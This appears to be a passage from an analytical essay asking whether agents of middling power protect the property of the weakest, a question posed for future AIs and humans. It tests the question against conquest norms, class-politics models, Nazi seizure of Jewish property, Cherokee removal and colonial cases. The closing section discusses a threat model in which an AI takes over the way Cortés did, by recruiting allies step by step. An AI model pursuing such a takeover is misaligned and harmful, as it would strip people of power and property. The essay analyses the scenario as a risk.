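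Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against taking another country's territory by force. The United States promoted the norm and helped write it into the UN Charter. Governments supported it partly out of self-interest, since they knew that quarrels over land had caused many wars. New states in Africa and the Middle East wrote similar commitments into their regional agreements. Kenya's ambassador told the UN in 2022 that African countries had accepted borders they didn't like because they wanted peace.

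But the Second World War also changed the incentives. Nuclear weapons made wars between great powers far more dangerous, and trade gave countries access to foreign resources without conquest. The United States and the Soviet Union could control weaker countries by changing their governments without changing their borders. These changes came at about the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects.

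The explanations have different implications for the weakest. If Kenya and countries like it sustain the norm because they fear a precedent, intermediate agents are acting as Assadi hopes. If the United States sustains it, the weak depend on the strongest party, and Fazal warned in her book that violent state death could return if American power or preferences changed. If trade is the reason, owners are safe as long as others gain more by buying than by stealing.

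Secure borders don't guarantee that a country controls what happens inside them, either. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming any Hungarian land. Fazal counts some American occupations, such as those of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths even though the borders stayed the same.

There have also been real conquests. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, the response was much weaker. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an interview with E-International Relations, Fazal guessed that an attempt to take all of Ukraine would have provoked a stronger reaction, and she called violations at the edges of the norm extremely risky for its future. She later wrote that the weak response had probably emboldened Putin.

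Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022 and declared four more Ukrainian regions annexed that September. Many countries sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but none went to war for Ukraine as the coalition had for Kuwait. Fazal points out that Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. At the end of 2025 Ukraine was still independent, but Russia held about a fifth of its territory.

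In September 2023 Azerbaijan seized Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that had governed itself for three decades. Russian peacekeepers were there but didn't stop the attack, and more than 100,000 people fled. Other countries recognised the region as part of Azerbaijan, and no UN member had recognised it as a state, so governments could tolerate its disappearance without weakening the norm that protected their own borders.

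The United States has become less reliable in defending the norm. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A year later several European countries sent small numbers of troops there, and Trump threatened them with tariffs, then withdrew the threat within days. Those countries were much weaker than the United States but much stronger than Greenland, and they had their own borders to worry about.

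## The middle class between rich and poor

Prussia and Austria were stronger than Poland and weaker than Russia, and they used that position to take Polish land. Within a state, the agents between the strong and the weak usually form a middle class, and people since Aristotle have hoped that it would keep the peace. In *Politics*, he divided citizens into the very rich, the very poor and those in between, and argued that a city does best when the middle group is large.

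Aristotle thought that people brought up in luxury never learn to obey and the very poor never learn to command, so a city with only these two classes becomes a city of masters and slaves. He also thought that the poor covet the goods of the rich. Middle-class citizens, he believed, have no reason to plot against others because they covet nobody's goods, and others have no reason to plot against them because they own nothing that others covet.

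Aristotle also argued that the middle class should be stronger than the other two classes together, or at least than either one alone, so that it can stop either from dominating. He didn't expect the rich and the poor to combine against it, since neither would be willing to serve the other.

A capability gradient can meet Aristotle's stricter condition and still fail to protect the weakest agent. The elimination game with five levels and a step ratio of 1.5 meets it, but the three middle levels use their majority to remove both the strongest agent and the weakest. Aristotle assumed that a dominant middle class would leave the others alone because it did not want what they had.

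The poor in Aristotle's argument were also citizens. The classicist Malcolm Schofield thinks Aristotle accepted that large democracies with many citizens of moderate means had the best realistic chance of coming close to his ideal. Schofield considers Athens the most obvious candidate. Athens had tens of thousands of slaves, and citizens of moderate means owned some of them. Aristotle defended slavery. A strong middle class may have protected poor citizens from rich ones, but it did nothing to free the slaves below them.

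### What the rich will accept

Acemoglu and Robinson give a modern version of the argument in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model the rich rule, and the poor sometimes get a chance to revolt. The rich can promise to share some of their income, but they can break the promise once the danger has passed. They can also use force or give other people the vote. The vote is more convincing than a promise because it transfers power, which the rich can't easily take back.

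After a transition to democracy, voters choose a single rate of income tax, and the state divides the revenue equally among everybody. Taxation also wastes some income. Under majority rule, the result is the rate preferred by the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by income. If the waste, as a fraction of average income, is half the square of the tax rate, then a voter's preferred rate is

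1 − (the voter's income ÷ average income),

or zero if the voter's income is above average.

Suppose the average income is 1. A poor person has 0.5, a middle-class person 0.8 and a rich person 3, and using force would cost each rich person 0.8. If about 55% of people are poor, the median voter is poor and chooses a tax rate of 50%. A rich person then pays 1.5 and gets 0.375 back, for a loss of 1.125. This is more than the 0.8 that force would cost, so the rich use force.

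Now suppose only about 45% of people are poor, 40% are middle-class and 15% are rich. The median voter is middle-class and chooses a tax rate of 20%. A rich person pays 0.6 and gets 0.18 back, and this net loss of 0.42 is small enough that the rich accept democracy.

| Outcome | Tax rate | Loss to a rich person | Income of a poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, poor median voter | 50% | 1.125 | 0.625 |
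| Democracy, middle-class median voter | 20% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Repression | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The middle class protects the poor from repression but limits what they receive. The poor would get more under the 50% tax, but the rich would never allow it. The example assumes that only the rich pay for repression. In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, every class loses the same share of its income, which here would be about 27%. Repression would then leave a poor person with 0.37, so the middle class would be even more useful to the poor.

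A redistributive tax also fits the definition of expropriation, since the rich don't consent to it and nobody pays them for it. So the middle class protects rich people's property too. The woman with the field doesn't belong to any of the three classes, because she owns property, like the rich, but has no more power than the poor, and perhaps less.

That matters because the poor in this model can threaten the rich with revolution. If a successful revolution would leave each poor person with less than 0.5, the poor won't revolt, and the rich can keep the tax at zero. If it would leave them between 0.5 and 0.58, the middle-class tax is enough to satisfy them. Above 0.58, they would revolt even against a middle-class democracy, so the rich use force. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this last case and note that a richer middle class can make repression more likely because it votes for lower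 taxes.

In the society with 45 poor people in every hundred, the middle class saves the poor from repression only if a revolution would destroy between about 74% and 77.5% of all income. Other numbers would widen or narrow this range, but the poor would always need some power of their own. Such a middle class reduces what the strong lose by making concessions to weak agents they already fear, but it gives the strong no reason to spare agents who pose no threat.

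### Which side the middle class takes

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a society in which the poor can't revolt without middle-class leaders. The rich then need to satisfy only the middle class. If the poor are a majority, the rich extend the vote only to the middle class. This resembles early European reforms, such as Britain's in the first half of the nineteenth century, which followed middle-class unrest.

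The poor still benefit from such a deal if the state shares the revenue equally, because the middle class can't vote money to itself without also voting some to the poor. If the middle class instead kept all the revenue from the 20% tax, a poor person would pay 0.1, get nothing back and be left with 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 that remains when only the rich pay for repression. Payments to particular groups would therefore matter a great deal to the poor, although Acemoglu and Robinson say they wouldn't change the thrust of their results, which mostly concern when democracy arises.

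The middle class can also help the poor after it has joined the rulers. In the example, a 50% tax would cost a middle-class person only about 3% of their income, while a rich person would lose 37.5%. If repression would cost everybody 10% of their income, the rich would prefer repression and the middle class would prefer democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this difference to explain the splits between hardliners and softliners in Latin American and southern European dictatorships. If the two classes decide together and every member counts equally, they use repression only when it costs less than about 27% of income. The softliners have less to lose by giving in, so they can favor democracy without caring about the poor or fearing that they will be next.

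Middle-class voters' choices also depend on what they expect to happen to them, as with Assadi's A AIs, which defend humans because they expect to become useless themselves. To estimate the size of this effect with the tax formula, suppose each middle-class voter has an even chance of becoming poor before the tax takes effect. The voter's expected income is then 0.65, so the preferred rate rises from 20% to 35%. At that rate, a poor person ends up with about 0.61 and a rich person loses about 0.76, still slightly less than the cost of repression.

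If the same voters did not fear becoming poor but had a one in five chance of becoming rich, their expected income would be 1.24, and they would want no tax. Old AIs that expect to become obsolete are like the voters who fear becoming poor. An AI that expects its owner to upgrade it every year is more like the voters who hope to become rich, so the woman should probably not count on its support.

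### Polarization and the number of groups

A middle class might not only change taxes and votes but also make society less likely to split into two hostile camps. In the early 1990s the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed a measure of this kind of division, which they call polarization. They assume that tension rises when people identify strongly with their own group and feel distant from other groups.

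The measure is a sum over all pairs of groups, with each pair counted in both directions. Each term is the distance between the two groups multiplied by one group's population share and by the other's share raised to the power 1 + α. The parameter α determines how much more strongly people identify with their group when it is larger.

Suppose two groups of equal size stand at 0 and 1 on a scale of income or ability. Polarization is then 0.25. It falls to 0.148 with three equal groups at 0, 0.5 and 1, and to 0.08 with five evenly spaced groups, a total drop of about two-thirds. Inequality changes much less: the average distance between two people picked at random is 0.5 with two groups and 0.4 with five. The distance between the strongest and the weakest stays the same.

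Fractionalization, another measure, is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It is 50% with two equal groups, 67% with three and 80% with five. Adding groups in the middle therefore makes a society less polarized but more fractionalized, and both measures predict conflict.

Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, compared 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, mostly in five-year periods. They counted a country as in conflict if fighting that involved the government killed at least 25 people in any year of the period. They controlled for population, income, past conflict, oil and diamonds, geography and democracy. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of ethnic polarization was associated with a rise in the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%, and the same move in fractionalization with a rise from 12% to 25%.

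Esteban and colleagues explain this by distinguishing public prizes from private ones. A public prize, such as political power or the dominance of one religion, is worth as much to each winner however many winners there are. A private prize, such as oil revenue, has to be divided, so each member of a small winning group gets more. In their theory, polarization matters more when the prize is public, and fractionalization matters more when it is private. To test this, they used autocracy as a sign of a large public prize and oil reserves as a sign of a large private one, and the data supported the theory.

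This is bad news for the woman, because her field is a private prize. In the theory, if people care as much about the other members of their group as about themselves, the intensity of conflict is roughly an average of the two measures, weighted by how public the prize is. With the evenly spaced groups above, going from two groups to five reduces conflict only if at least 64% of the prize's value is public. So a capability gradient might reduce fighting over who makes the laws and increase fighting over land, chips and electricity.

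Esteban and colleagues studied countries divided by ethnicity and measured the distance between groups by how closely related their languages were. Differences in ability may not work the same way. They also measured fighting, and a strong group can rob a weak one without any. Even so, their argument should worry anyone who relies on neighbours of similar ability. Studies of income inequality have not found a clear link with conflict, perhaps because the poor have a reason to fight the rich but lack the means. When ethnic groups have similar incomes, however, the winners can drive the losers out of the jobs and trades they compete for. Agents at neighbouring levels may therefore gain more from removing one another than agents at opposite ends of the gradient.

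### Is property safer where the middle class is larger?

The Center for Global Development has published a weaker form of Aristotle's claim, that a large enough middle class makes good government more likely but not inevitable. The best-known evidence comes from *The Middle Class Consensus and Economic Development* (Easterly 2001), which compared about 100 countries. Easterly defined the middle class as the middle three-fifths of the population by income and found that its share of total income ranged from 30% to 58%.

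Rich countries might have large middle classes because they are rich, so simply comparing countries could mislead. Easterly tried to avoid this problem by using only the differences in the middle-class share that he could trace to commodity and oil exports. Economic historians had argued that crops suited to large plantations concentrated wealth in a few hands. He used tropical location as a proxy for commodity exports because tropical countries more often export raw commodities.

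Countries with a middle-class share 7 percentage points higher had average incomes 3.4 times as high and grew one percentage point faster per year. They also had stronger political rights and fewer revolutions, coups and constitutional changes. These results depend on the assumption that a tropical location affects prosperity only through the distribution of income, although tropical diseases are an obvious alternative explanation. Easterly found no significant direct effect of location, but allowing for one weakened the result for growth, and he warned that he might be overstating the role of the middle class.

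One of his less noticed results bears more directly on the weakest. The share of people who belonged to minorities at risk of discrimination or violent oppression was larger in ethnically diverse countries, but he found no significant connection between that share and the size of the middle class. That doesn't prove there is none. But the woman belongs to a minority, and although countries with large middle classes had fewer coups, they didn't clearly have fewer threatened minorities.

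Keefer and Knack studied property more directly in *Polarization, politics, and property rights*, comparing countries using a common index of how secure contracts and property are. Countries with more unequal incomes, more unequal landholdings or more ethnic tension had less secure property. When they controlled for this security, the relationship between inequality and slow growth became considerably weaker, which suggests that insecure property is part of why unequal countries grow more slowly.

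They argue that polarization makes large policy changes more likely, including changes to the guarantees that protect property. The tax formula gives an extreme example. Suppose a country is split almost evenly between people with an income of 0.5 and people with an income of 3, and everybody votes. If the poor have one more voter than the rich, the tax rate is about 71%. If two poor people become rich, it falls to zero. With a large group in the middle, a few such moves would leave the median voter, and therefore the tax, unchanged.

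Causation could also run the other way, with insecure property increasing inequality and keeping the middle class small. Where the state protects property badly, the rich can hire guards and influence judges, and then profit from other people's insecurity. National averages can also hide what happens to small groups. A state may deal very reliably with factory owners while it drives members of a minority out of their shops.

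### Protection for whom?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich fear the poor. The political scientists Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and democratization* (2014) that democracy usually comes instead from newly rich groups' fear of the rulers. As groups such as merchants and manufacturers grow rich under a government in which they have no say, they have more to lose if the rulers seize their wealth, so they demand political power to protect themselves.

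In an earlier paper, Ansell and Samuels compare China in 1880 with Britain in 1867. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income. China's was only 0.24, because nearly everybody was equally poor, while Britain's was 0.51. Britain, but not China, became a democracy over the following decades. Swedish inequality was also rising towards its historical peak in the decades before the country's first democratic election in 1911. In Ansell and Samuels's statistical tests across countries, unequal incomes made a transition to democracy more likely, while unequal ownership of land made it less likely.

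These rising groups are intermediate agents that want secure property, as Assadi hopes AIs will, but they want it for themselves. In the paper's basic model, the masses at the bottom take no political action. The landed elite takes part of everybody else's income and provides nothing in return. If the middle group wins power, it sets one tax rate for everybody and spends the money on public goods.

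Suppose the elite had been taking 30%, and the new rate is 20%. Someone with an income of 0.5 now keeps 0.4 instead of 0.35, and gets some use from the new roads and schools. Nobody acted on behalf of the masses, and they benefit only because the middle group in the model cannot set one rate for itself and another for them. AIs that campaigned for secure property could instead ask for a law that protected only AIs.

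Some middle classes don't make demands of their rulers. Bryn Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) uses surveys from post-communist countries to argue that middle-class support for democracy depends on how people entered the middle class. A government can enlarge the middle class by hiring more officials, teachers, doctors and managers of state companies. These people have education and comfortable incomes, but they depend on the government for their salaries and careers. Rosenfeld finds that they are less likely to support democracy than middle-class people who earn their living elsewhere.

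Many intermediate AIs might be in the same position. The bookkeeping AI could have savings, a good reputation and good reason to fear a precedent, but if it rents its computers from the strongest AIs, they could switch it off for objecting. Counting the agents between the top and the bottom would then overstate how many could resist. An upload that owned its own hardware, or an augmented human who needed none, would be more help to the woman than a much cleverer AI that ran on somebody else's machines.

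### The seizure of Jewish property in Germany

In Nazi Germany, many people in the middle helped expropriate the Jewish minority and profited from it. In 1933 Jews made up less than 1% of the German population and owned about 100,000 businesses, many of them small shops. Some Jews were rich and some were poor, but many were shopkeepers, doctors and lawyers who competed with non-Jewish Germans in the same occupations. Like the woman with the field, they had property and very little power to defend it.

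In April 1933 the government organised a boycott of Jewish businesses and began dismissing Jewish civil servants. Later measures drove Jews out of one occupation after another. Officials, party members and competitors pressed Jewish owners to sell, and those who needed money to emigrate often had to accept whatever they were offered. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, about two-thirds of Jewish businesses had closed or passed to non-Jews by 1938, and desperate owners often received only 20 or 30% of what a business was worth. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government fined the Jewish population one billion Reichsmarks and forced most of the remaining businesses to close or change hands.

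The state and large companies took a great deal, but so did ordinary people. Shopkeepers lost their competitors or bought them out, and doctors and lawyers took over patients and clients. The historian Frank Bajohr, in *"Aryanisation" in Hamburg* (2002), estimated that at least 100,000 people in and around the city bought goods taken from Jews at wartime auctions. These buyers were too weak to rob their neighbours without the state, just as the settlers who wanted Cherokee land were too weak to remove the Cherokee nation by themselves. But they helped the state willingly, and afterwards they had reason to hope that the owners would never return.

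More than half of Germany's Jews had emigrated by the start of the war. The state deported and murdered most of those who remained, and confiscated whatever they still owned.

Several of the defences that Hanson and Grace hoped for were present. Jews lived among other Germans, served with them in the First World War and often married them. Many people had one or two Jewish grandparents, so there was no gap between the two populations. In 1935 the Nazi government still classified people with three or four Jewish grandparents as Jews, and put most of those with one or two into "mixed" categories, which it treated less harshly. The people in between created more administrative work for officials and gave them a reason to define degrees of exclusion, but they did not prevent the seizure of Jewish property. They also had a strong incentive to prove that they belonged on the safer side.

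The economic cost did not stop the expropriation either. In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger (2021) studied large German companies that forced out their senior Jewish managers. The companies' share prices, dividends and returns fell and stayed lower for years. The total loss in market value was about 1.8% of Germany's national product. Assadi expects strong agents to avoid seizures that damage the economy, but here many of the people who gained were not the ones who bore the losses. A shopkeeper who bought his rival's shop for a quarter of its value had little reason to care about the share prices of large companies.

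Non-Jewish owners may have believed they were safe, and most of them did keep their property during the 1930s. But Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had given the Nazi party money before it came to power, fled the country in 1939 after objecting to the war, and the government confiscated his fortune. By then a precedent for taking property was well established.

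## The Cherokee, the settlers and the federal government

By 1830, the federal government and the state of Georgia were both helping white farmers who wanted Cherokee land in Georgia, as officials in Germany later helped the buyers of Jewish property. The federal government was the strongest party in the dispute, followed by Georgia. A single settler had little power, but Georgia had almost 78,000 white males aged 15 or over. The Cherokee were a self-governing nation, and an 1835 census counted 16,542 of them in four states, including 8,946 in Georgia. The weakest were the 1,592 people whom Cherokee owners held as slaves.

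### Two promises about the same land

In the Compact of 1802, the United States paid Georgia $1.25 million for its western lands, which became Alabama and Mississippi. It also promised to end Indian ownership of land inside Georgia. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs later reported that the government had to do this only when it could act "peaceably and on reasonable terms". But the United States had guaranteed the Cherokee the land they still held in a treaty of 1791. It could keep both promises only if the Cherokee agreed to sell.

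President Thomas Jefferson hoped that farming would persuade Indians to sell land. In *To Benjamin Hawkins Washington, Feb. 18, 1803*, he told the government's agent among the southern nations that Indians who farmed would need much less land and could sell the rest. He also admitted that Georgia was pressing him for a piece of Creek territory and that he would find it hard to resist. He was blunter that month in *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, where he wrote that government trading posts would sell goods cheaply and that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then pay with land. He added that if any tribe took up arms, the United States could seize its whole country and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to others.

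Guive Assadi told AXRP that Jefferson's "semi-coerced sale" was economically rational, though not necessarily just, and might even have left the Cherokee better off. He calls the policy of Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, a deviation from it. But Jefferson's letters already contain the threat of removal, and his administration made the promise to Georgia. A history excerpted in Perlego's *Indian Removal Act* describes removal as more a continuation of earlier land policy than a departure from it, because the government again worked hard to get Indian signatures on treaties.

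The Cherokee did take up much of what Jefferson offered. They farmed, set up a supreme court in 1822, adopted a constitution modelled on the American one in 1827 and started a newspaper in 1828. But they used these institutions to hold on to their land. Georgia strongly opposed a permanent Cherokee government and moved faster to take the land, much as Russia had responded to Poland's reforms.

The Cherokee government also took property from people weaker than its own citizens. In 1824 it forbade slaves to own horses, cattle or pigs, and gave them a year to sell their animals before confiscating any that remained. The constitution of 1827 barred people of African descent from office. Cherokee leaders had good reason to fear for their own property, like the weaker AIs in Assadi's argument, but this did not make them respect the property of the people below them.

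### A lottery for occupied land

In the winter of 1826–27, a group of southern members of Congress planned how to make the Indian nations leave. The states would extend their own laws over Indian territory, and the federal government would have to put down any uprising. Georgia added Cherokee land to its counties in 1828, and the next year it passed a law that cancelled all Cherokee law from June 1830. It also barred Indians from testifying against white people in court, so a settler could rob a Cherokee farmer with little fear of punishment. Reports of gold in 1829 brought a rush of prospectors.

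Jackson told the southern nations to move west or submit to state law. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) follows the bill that let him negotiate their removal. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 19, but the House nearly stopped it. One member proposed sending three commissioners, from states with no claim to the land, to ask the nations whether they wanted to go. The House tied three times on procedural votes, and the Speaker broke each tie in Jackson's favour before the bill passed by 102 to 97. The Constitution gave the slave states extra seats by counting three-fifths of their slaves, who could not vote, and without those seats the bill would probably have failed.

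The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In March 1832 it decided *Worcester v. Georgia* in the Cherokee's favour. Georgia had sentenced two white missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. The Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia began giving away Cherokee land in October 1832 and kept the missionaries in prison until January 1833.

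Georgia distributed the Cherokee land by lottery. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) reports that any white man over 18 who had lived in Georgia for three years could enter for 12.5 cents, and that more than 97% of those eligible did. About 15,000 of them, or 19%, won a parcel, usually of 160 acres. By 1850 such a parcel was worth up to $700, more than 900 days' pay for an unskilled labourer.

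At that price, a ticket was worth about $130 on average. Since $700 was also close to the median wealth, an ordinary entrant could expect to gain about 19% of what he owned. By the rule used earlier for coalitions of AIs, he should have refused to take part only if the seizure would raise his own chance of later losing everything by more than 19 percentage points. It's hard to believe that many white Georgians thought the risk was anywhere near that large.

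Winners could sell their claims immediately, although Cherokee families still lived on the land and had signed no treaty giving it up. So for several years thousands of Georgians held claims that depended on the Cherokee leaving. Bleakley and Ferrie found in *Up from Poverty?* that winning mostly moved white men from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top and left the bottom largely unaffected.

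### The treaty and the removal

The pressure eventually split the Cherokee. John Ross, the principal chief, opposed removal, as did most of the nation. A smaller group around Major Ridge, his son John and the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot came to favour a treaty. In December 1835 a federal commissioner met 300 to 500 of the more than 16,000 Cherokee at New Echota, their capital, and signed a treaty with them. It gave the nation $5 million and land in the West in exchange for all its land in the East. No Cherokee council had approved the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority.

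Soldiers began rounding up Cherokee families in May 1838. Jenkins and Gray, following the historian Jeffrey Ostler, put the deaths at about 5,000, including some 2,000 in internment camps before the main journey began. Butler, the missionary whom Georgia had jailed, travelled with the Cherokee and estimated over 4,000 deaths, according to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears*. The demographer Russell Thornton's figure of more than 10,000 is the total loss of population, which includes children who were never born. About 1,000 Cherokee in Tennessee and North Carolina escaped the roundup, and their descendants are now the Eastern Band.

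The people the Cherokee held as slaves went west too. Their owners' loss didn't free them, and by 1860 Cherokee owners held about 2,500 slaves. In June 1839 unknown killers murdered both Ridges and Boudinot, so the men who had cooperated with the strongest party got little protection from it.

### Who wanted the land?

Of two explanations, the evidence better fits the one in which settlers wanted the land and the federal government, the strongest party, could not or would not restrain them. The other is that the government itself wanted the land and took it, and successive presidents were happy to acquire Indian land when they could get it cheaply. But Jefferson was already worrying in 1792, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to David Campbell*, that seizures would lead to an expensive war.

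The federal government was also divided. Religious groups and towns, mostly in the free states of the North, sent Congress a large number of petitions against removal. In districts where Jackson had won no more than about 55% of the vote in 1828, members of Congress who supported removal lost a significant share of their votes at the next election. Jenkins and Gray conclude that no other policy of that Congress mattered as much to voters. These opponents of removal were in no danger of losing their own farms to a lottery, but they came within a few votes of stopping the bill. Some objected to a breach of faith, and others disliked Jackson or the spread of slavery.

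Assadi attributes the removal partly to racist ideology and partly to a lack of police to keep white settlers out. Policing a long frontier was difficult, but Jackson withdrew federal troops from the Cherokee goldfields in 1830 at Georgia's request, and in 1838 the army and state militias assembled about 7,000 men to remove the Cherokee. Jackson was also willing to confront a state. When South Carolina declared federal tariffs void in November 1832, he threatened to use force, and Congress authorised it the following March.

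That quarrel made things worse for the Cherokee. Jackson needed Georgia to stay out of it, and his allies pressed the governor to release the missionaries so that the two disputes wouldn't merge. Georgia was pivotal, as in the coalition games, because its support could strengthen or weaken the federal government against South Carolina, while the Cherokee had no such support to offer.

Settlers also gained land without paying for the soldiers. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that this helps explain why relations with Indians shifted from treaties towards war as the United States built up a standing army. Similarly, the strongest AIs might have no use for the woman's field but still let weaker AIs take it, because they need the weaker AIs' support more than hers.

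### How far the precedent spread

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other nations could no longer take American offers seriously and the Indian wars became worse and more expensive.

The nearest cases don't fit this very well. The Choctaw were the first to sign, in September 1830, after federal negotiators bribed influential men. According to Jenkins and Gray, that success made the later treaties easier to obtain. The Creeks and Chickasaws signed in 1832, when squatters were pouring onto their land, and the Creeks expected no protection from the courts. In these cases the precedent seems to have discouraged resistance.

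The Seminoles in Florida did fight, for seven years. The United States spent at least $30 million on the war, at least six times the price in the Cherokee treaty, and lost about 1,500 soldiers. The treaty can't have caused the war, because Seminole fighters destroyed an American column on 28 December 1835, the day before the signing at New Echota. Many Seminole chiefs said they had never agreed to their own removal or had signed under pressure. The war is good evidence that robbing people can be expensive, but weaker evidence that robbing one group makes others harder to deal with.

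Other Native nations kept signing treaties after the Removal Act. The United States ratified about 370 before Congress ended the practice in 1871, most of them after the Act. Many nations signed because they had no better choice, and they may well have trusted the government less. The later wars in the West also had other causes, such as gold, railways and the destruction of the bison herds, so Assadi's claim is plausible but hard to establish. Even if it's right, almost none of the losses from a war in Dakota fell on a man who had won 160 acres in Georgia.

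White owners had little reason to fear expropriation, as an earlier dispute in Georgia shows. In 1795 the state sold a huge area, much of it still Indian country, to companies that had bribed its legislators, and the next year it cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court ruled in 1810 that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had bought it from the companies, and in 1814 Congress set aside up to $5 million to pay those with claims. The Cherokee later won in the same court but still lost their land.

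White Georgians lost a great deal of what the law had counted as property in 1865, when slavery ended without compensation. But that loss followed a civil war over slavery and did not depend on the Cherokee precedent. Georgia punished white people who took the Cherokee side, including the missionaries, but it left white ownership of land alone.

The United States continued to take land from Native Americans. The Removal Act had allowed the president to guarantee the new western lands to the Indian nations forever. But from the 1890s Congress broke up the Cherokee lands into individual plots and closed the Cherokee courts, and in 1907 the territory became part of the state of Oklahoma. Across the country, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The Cherokee therefore had good reason to fear being next, while their white neighbours did not, as Grace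 expects when there is an obvious dividing line between groups.

### Tlaxcala and the Indian princes

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often conquerors take everything, and he is largely right. He told AXRP that Aztec royals became Spanish nobles and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. But Tlaxcala was on the winning side. It was an independent state that the Aztec empire had surrounded but not conquered. Its warriors fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then joined him. They sheltered his men after the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and helped him capture the city in 1521.

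In return, the Spanish crown let Tlaxcala govern itself under a native council and didn't grant its people's tribute and labour to individual Spaniards, as it did with whole communities elsewhere. Its nobles could ride horses and carry swords. But Tlaxcala still owed the crown maize every year, and Spanish ranchers gradually took over land in its valleys despite royal orders. Tlaxcalans also fought for Spain in Guatemala and settled the northern frontier of New Spain. Tlaxcala, an intermediate agent, did fairly well by helping a newcomer defeat the strongest local power, and then helped the newcomer conquer weaker peoples.

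Assadi's other example is Hyderabad, a large state in southern India whose rulers kept their throne under the British. It was one of more than 500 princely states, which together covered about two-fifths of British-ruled India. In 1853 its ruler had to hand over the province of Berar because he owed the East India Company money for troops it had pressed him to maintain, which is very close to what Jefferson had in mind. Assadi says the royals kept their lands until 1948. Indian troops ended the ruler's power that year, but he kept palaces, jewels and an annual allowance, and India abolished such allowances only in 1971.

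The princes offer better support for Assadi's argument than the Cherokee do. Between 1848 and 1856 the Company annexed Satara, Nagpur, Jhansi and several other states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then Awadh, on the grounds that its ruler governed badly. Other rulers could see that they might be next, and anger about the annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Several important princes, including the ruler of Hyderabad, stayed loyal and helped the British survive it. In 1858 Queen Victoria renounced further annexations and promised to respect the princes' rights, and her government mostly kept that promise.

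So fear of precedent did restrain a conqueror here, after the frightened owners had shown that they could help or seriously harm it. The peasants of the princely states could do neither on their own, and they kept paying taxes to princes whose position was now more secure.

### What happened in Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that benefited the conquerors. He says it is a poor guide to AI because the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. Both points are fair, but the history he gave on AXRP needs correcting.

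The British sent the surviving Aboriginal people of Tasmania to Flinders Island, off its north-east coast. About 200 went there in the early 1830s, and only 47 were still alive when the government moved them back in 1847. Most of the others died of disease, especially lung disease.

Aboriginal Tasmanians are not extinct. Many descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, as Assadi mentioned, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at the Flinders Island settlement and recorded songs in her own language around 1900. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Disputes about who belongs to the community mostly concern family records and community recognition, and genetic tests haven't settled them.

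From 1830 the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with Aboriginal people, although Assadi also says that negotiation was impossible because nobody had the authority to do it. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that Aboriginal leaders agreed to leave partly because Robinson promised that they could return. The fighting was also more organised than Assadi suggests. The governor declared martial law in 1828 and sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in 1830 to drive Aboriginal people out.

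A British minister warned the governor in 1830 that the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave a lasting stain on the British government. But the colony had been granting Aboriginal hunting grounds to sheep farmers for years. Here too, the settlers in the middle wanted the land more than the strongest party did. They were so much more powerful than the Aboriginal people that they needed only modest help to take it.

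### Two readings for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, sees the conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he rejects the idea that an AI would first need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards' weapons were better but not unbeatable, and many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. They won by persuading people to obey them, starting small and adding allies after each victory. A commenter in the discussion of his talk said that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. On Grace's account, a thief needs a majority of the power, and Cortés gained one by adding allies as he went.

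Epidemics helped the Spaniards too, and it's unclear how much of their success came from diplomacy. But if Kokotajlo is right, a capability gradient could make a takeover easier. Agents at neighbouring levels have quarrels, as Tlaxcala and the Mexica did, and a strong newcomer can use these to recruit allies.

Assadi draws a different lesson from the same history. He expects expropriation if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and much less if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside human institutions. The two views are partly compatible, because Kokotajlo explains how conquerors gain power and Assadi asks what people keep afterwards. Assadi told AXRP that the Spaniards made Aztec royals into nobles because it made the country easier to run. The woman with the field can't count on similar treatment, since AIs wouldn't need her help to govern anyone.

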